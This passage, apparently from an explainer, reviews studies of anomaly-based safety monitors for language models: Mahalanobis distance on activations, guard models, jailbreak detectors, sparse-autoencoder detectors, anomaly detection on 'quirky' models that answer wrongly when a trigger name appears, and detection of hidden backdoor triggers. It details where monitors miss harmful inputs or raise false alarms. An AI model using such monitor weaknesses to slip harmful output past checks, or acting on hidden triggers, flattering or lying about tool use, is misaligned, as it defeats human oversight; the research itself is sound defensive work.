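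| Chat | Activations | Distance | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question in English | (2, 0.1) | 1.4 | No |
| Harmful request in English | (5, 0.1) | 2.7 | No |
| Request for a recipe in Swahili | (1, 2) | 20.0 | Yes |

The recipe request has a squared distance of 400.25, and the language accounts for 400 of it. The harmful request is further from the mean in plain distance, but it differs in an activation that varies a lot among the trusted chats. The trusted chats can't show that language is irrelevant to harm. A request in a new document format would cause the same error if some activation responded to the format and had barely varied among the trusted chats.

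Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, tested this case. They used Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, to train a *guard model*, which is a classifier that learns from conversations labelled safe or unsafe. They then added a Mahalanobis distance, computed from the guard model's activations on safe conversations, to the classifier's score. Other versions added *perplexity*, which measures how poorly a language model predicts the text. They set each threshold to flag 1% of familiar safe chats and tested the monitors on seven kinds of failure missing from training, such as extreme flattery and lies about using software tools. They also tested 500 harmless chats that they had machine-translated into Swahili:

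| Monitor | Average share of failures caught | Harmless Swahili chats flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Guard model alone | 38.8% | 0.0% |
| With perplexity | 43.1% | 10.9% |
| With Mahalanobis distance | 44.8% | 98.4% |
| With Mahalanobis distance, after adding 20 Swahili chats | 44.8% | 7.6% |

Adding the distance raised the share of failures caught by 6 percentage points, but it raised the false positive rate on Swahili by 98 points. The combined monitor caught only 1.8% of the chats in which a model wrote insecure code, while flagging 98.4% of the harmless Swahili chats at the same threshold. Its AUROC for insecure code against Swahili is therefore at most 0.03.

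The guard model's rate was much lower, at 0.0%, but it also caught none of the insecure code and only 0.6% of the lies about missing tools. It may give low scores to most unfamiliar chats, harmful or not. Feng and colleagues did not test it on harmful Swahili chats, which would have shown whether it can recognise harm in that language.

Adding only 20 harmless Swahili chats to the data used to fit the Gaussian removed most of the false alarms. The distance formula may explain why so few were enough. If a new group makes up a share p of the data, the squared distance of its average is at most (1 − p)/p, however unusual the group is, because the group itself increases the variance in its direction. With 20 Swahili chats and all 85,164 conversations in the guard model's training set, the limit would be about 4,260. The limit is lower in practice because the Gaussian uses only the safe conversations.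 Feng and colleagues give 50 to 100 as the typical range of distances, so an ordinary chat at 75 has a squared distance of 5,625, which is above the limit for the Swahili average.

The larger variance also lowers the distance of harmful chats in Swahili. Recall stayed at 44.8%, but this doesn't rule out that the monitor misses more of these chats, because none of the seven sets of failures consists of Swahili chats. The 20 chats may also do little to lower the scores of harmless inputs in other languages or new document formats, which the study did not test.

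### Medical images and other new subjects

*Vision-language models* take images as well as text. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) examines detectors of *jailbreaks*, attacks that try to make a model produce content it should refuse. One detector, JailDAM, uses an autoencoder trained only on harmless inputs. It uses features from CLIP, a separate network that represents images and text, rather than the protected model's activations.

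The study trained JailDAM on a general collection of harmless image questions and tested it on attacks and more questions from that collection. It then added two kinds of harmless input to the test that were missing from training: questions about medical images and instructions with no image. The AUROC fell from 0.913 to 0.706, and precision fell from 94.9% to 56.9%. Precision would have fallen somewhat even if the false positive rate had stayed constant, because the second test contained more harmless inputs. The study doesn't report the false positive rate for either test.

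The average reconstruction errors are clearer evidence. They were 0.099 for familiar harmless questions, 0.158 for attacks and 0.166 for medical questions, so the medical questions looked slightly more abnormal than the attacks. The instructions without images had low errors, although they were also new to the detector.

A simple Mahalanobis distance on the activations of LLaVA, an open vision-language model, did better than JailDAM on JailDAM's original test, with an AUROC of 0.994 against 0.955. But that test contained no new kinds of harmless input, so the result doesn't show that using activations prevents high scores for such inputs.

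Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, did test new subjects with activations, using six text models with 1.5 to 26 billion parameters. Their detectors trained on about 206,000 safe examples for each model. One of these detectors, FreqMask-KM, works in four steps:

1. A *sparse autoencoder* converts the activations into a much longer list of features, of which only a few are active for any input. For some of the models, about 100 of 16,384 are active.
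2. The software sorts the safe examples into clusters.
3. It keeps only the features that are active most often across all the safe examples.
4. It scores a new input by its distance from the nearest cluster's centre, using only those features.

The next table compares its AUROC in two tests. The first measures how well it separates harmful inputs from familiar safe ones. The second adds two kinds of harmless input that were missing from training: everyday situations to complete, from HellaSwag, and ordinary requests for help, from another dataset.

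| Model | Familiar safe inputs only | With new harmless subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.762 | 0.265 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.914 | 0.522 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 0.937 | 0.712 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.915 | 0.386 |
| GPT-oss 20B | 0.900 | 0.750 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.856 | 0.454 |

On three of the six models, a random harmless input was more likely than not to score higher than a random harmful one. The new subjects must have made up a large part of the test. On Qwen3, the AUROC fell from 0.915 to 0.386. Even if every new input had scored above every harmful one, roughly 58% of the harmless inputs would have had to be new to cause that drop. The pooled AUROC would fall less in ordinary traffic with fewer new subjects.

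Chen and colleagues also prove that, with enough safe data and under certain assumptions, a fitted detector makes nearly the same decisions on safe inputs as an ideal version of itself. The theorem covers only safe inputs from the same distribution as the training data, so it does not rule out false alarms on new subjects.

### "Quirky" models

Monitors can also have trouble telling an unusual internal process from an unfamiliar prompt. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025), led by the research group EleutherAI, studies models known to use two different processes. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on simple tasks such as arithmetic, comparing city populations and recognising sentiment. The models should answer correctly if a prompt contains one of 16 names like Alice, and apply a faulty rule if it contains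 one of 16 names like Bob.

The trusted set contained easy questions with four of the Alice-like names. The test used hard questions with twelve other names of each type. Every harmless test question was therefore unfamiliar in difficulty and name, and to succeed, the detector had to give it a lower score than an equally unfamiliar question with a Bob-like name.

Averaged over tasks, the Mahalanobis distance on activations had an AUROC of 0.816 for Mistral and 0.741 for Llama. The local outlier factor did slightly better, with 0.846 and 0.762. The two methods mostly did well on the same tasks and layers, with a correlation of 0.97. On arithmetic, detectors often separated the two groups perfectly, at least at the best layer. But on city populations, the Mahalanobis distance performed at chance for Llama, even though the model had learned the faulty rule.

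Some earlier success probably came from the names in the questions. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) fitted a Gaussian to the outputs of probes on easy trusted questions, all of which contained the name Alice. Johnston and colleagues suspected that detectors could succeed on such data by noticing that "Alice" was missing. When they used more names, detection on Mistral got worse or failed to improve on every task except modular addition. A detector that flags unfamiliar names can get a high AUROC if the only unfamiliar name in the test is Bob, but it would also flag questions with another new name, such as Carol, even when the model answers them honestly.

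Two of the datasets accidentally contained another harmless change. In both, the correct answer was almost always "true" for the easy questions and almost always "false" for the hard ones. For Mistral, the Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 0.867 on the dataset about city populations and 0.464 on the one about science. Detection can therefore work well on one task and fail on another when both contain the same kind of harmless shift.

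The faulty rule sometimes gives the right answer, and an alarm on such a question is a false alarm only if the monitor is meant to catch wrong answers. For Mistral, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.828 on questions where the rule's answer was right, compared with 0.790 where it was wrong.

Johnston and colleagues report only AUROCs, so the false positive rate is unknown. Their test also had no familiar harmless questions to compare with the unfamiliar ones. Adding easy questions with the four trusted names would show how much of the error is due to unfamiliarity.

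A threshold that works on ordinary chats may raise too many false alarms on other inputs. *Watch the Weights* (2025) tried to detect prompts containing hidden triggers, which make a model misbehave, by measuring how much fine-tuning had changed the model's activations. With the threshold set to flag 2% of 5,000 everyday prompts, the method flagged a much higher share of harmful requests that contained no trigger. These are false alarms for a trigger detector, but because the requests were harmful, the result is only indirect evidence about unfamiliar harmless inputs.

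### What labelled attacks change

Safety classifiers and probes trained on a model's activations learn from labelled harmful examples, so they are not models of normality. They can still wrongly flag unfamiliar harmless inputs, because the labels don't constrain their scores on those inputs.

Representational Contrastive Scoring, the method proposed in the study of JailDAM, combines distances with such labels. It takes the activations of the last token before the model replies and uses a small network to reduce them to 256 numbers. One version, MCD, takes the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest group of harmless inputs and subtracts the distance to the nearest group of known attacks. Another, KCD, does the same with distances to the 50th-nearest neighbour in each class. An input far from both classes then gets a score near zero instead of a very high one.

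The subtraction doesn't remove all false alarms. The honest drone seller at (5, 6) scores 7.8 − 6.1 = 1.7 on the plain-distance version of this score, so a threshold of 0 would still flag the seller. The Christmas tree seller at (−5, 6) scores −3.0 and passes.

The main test contained 1,000 harmless inputs, all from datasets that were missing from training. They included photographs with questions from blind people, and harmless questions worded like dangerous ones. The table gives average results for the layer with the fewest false alarms:

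| Detector | Trains on attacks | Attacks caught | Harmless inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailDAM | No | 70.6% | 27.1% |
| JailDAM with a second autoencoder for attacks | Yes | 93.4% | 24.4% |
| KCD on LLaVA | Yes | 94.1% | 10.1% |
| MCD on LLaVA | Yes | 97.2% | 15.2% |
| KCD on Qwen2.5-VL | Yes | 96.1% | 17.8% |
| MCD on Qwen2.5-VL | Yes | 98.2% | 24.2% |

Adding attacks to JailDAM's training helped it catch more attacks but hardly reduced its false alarms, at least at the thresholds the study used. KCD and MCD did better on LLaVA, but they still flagged at least one in ten harmless inputs. The study doesn't report how often they flag familiar harmless inputs, so novelty may not explain all of these alarms. Some of the harmless questions were also chosen because they resemble dangerous ones.

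Detectors that use neither distances nor labelled attacks can also raise false alarms. JailGuard alters an input several times and treats large differences between the model's answers as a sign of an attack. It flagged 51.9% of the harmless inputs on Qwen2.5-VL, partly because rotating a harmless photograph can change the answer.

Chen and colleagues used a few labels to correct their detectors without retraining them. They noticed that harmful inputs and new harmless inputs tend to fall into different clusters of the safe data, so they rescaled and shifted the scores separately in each cluster. They chose these adjustments using 1% of the harmful data and 1% of the data on the new harmless subjects. FreqMask-KM's AUROC rose to between 0.962 and 0.986, compared with 0.953 to 0.981 for a supervised probe. They report false positive rates of 12% to 92% before the correction and at most 4.1%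 after it.

The corrected detector is no longer a pure normality model, because it has used labelled harmful inputs. It can also miss harmful chats in ways that the average result hides. If most new harmless chats fall into one cluster with raw scores around 50, and the correction subtracts 40 from every score there, a harmful chat in that cluster with a raw score of 50 gets 10 and passes. The calibration data also came from the same two harmless subjects as the test data, so the low false positive rate may not hold for a third subject. Calibrating on HellaSwag alone and then testing on the requests for help would show whether the correction works on a subject absent from the calibration data.
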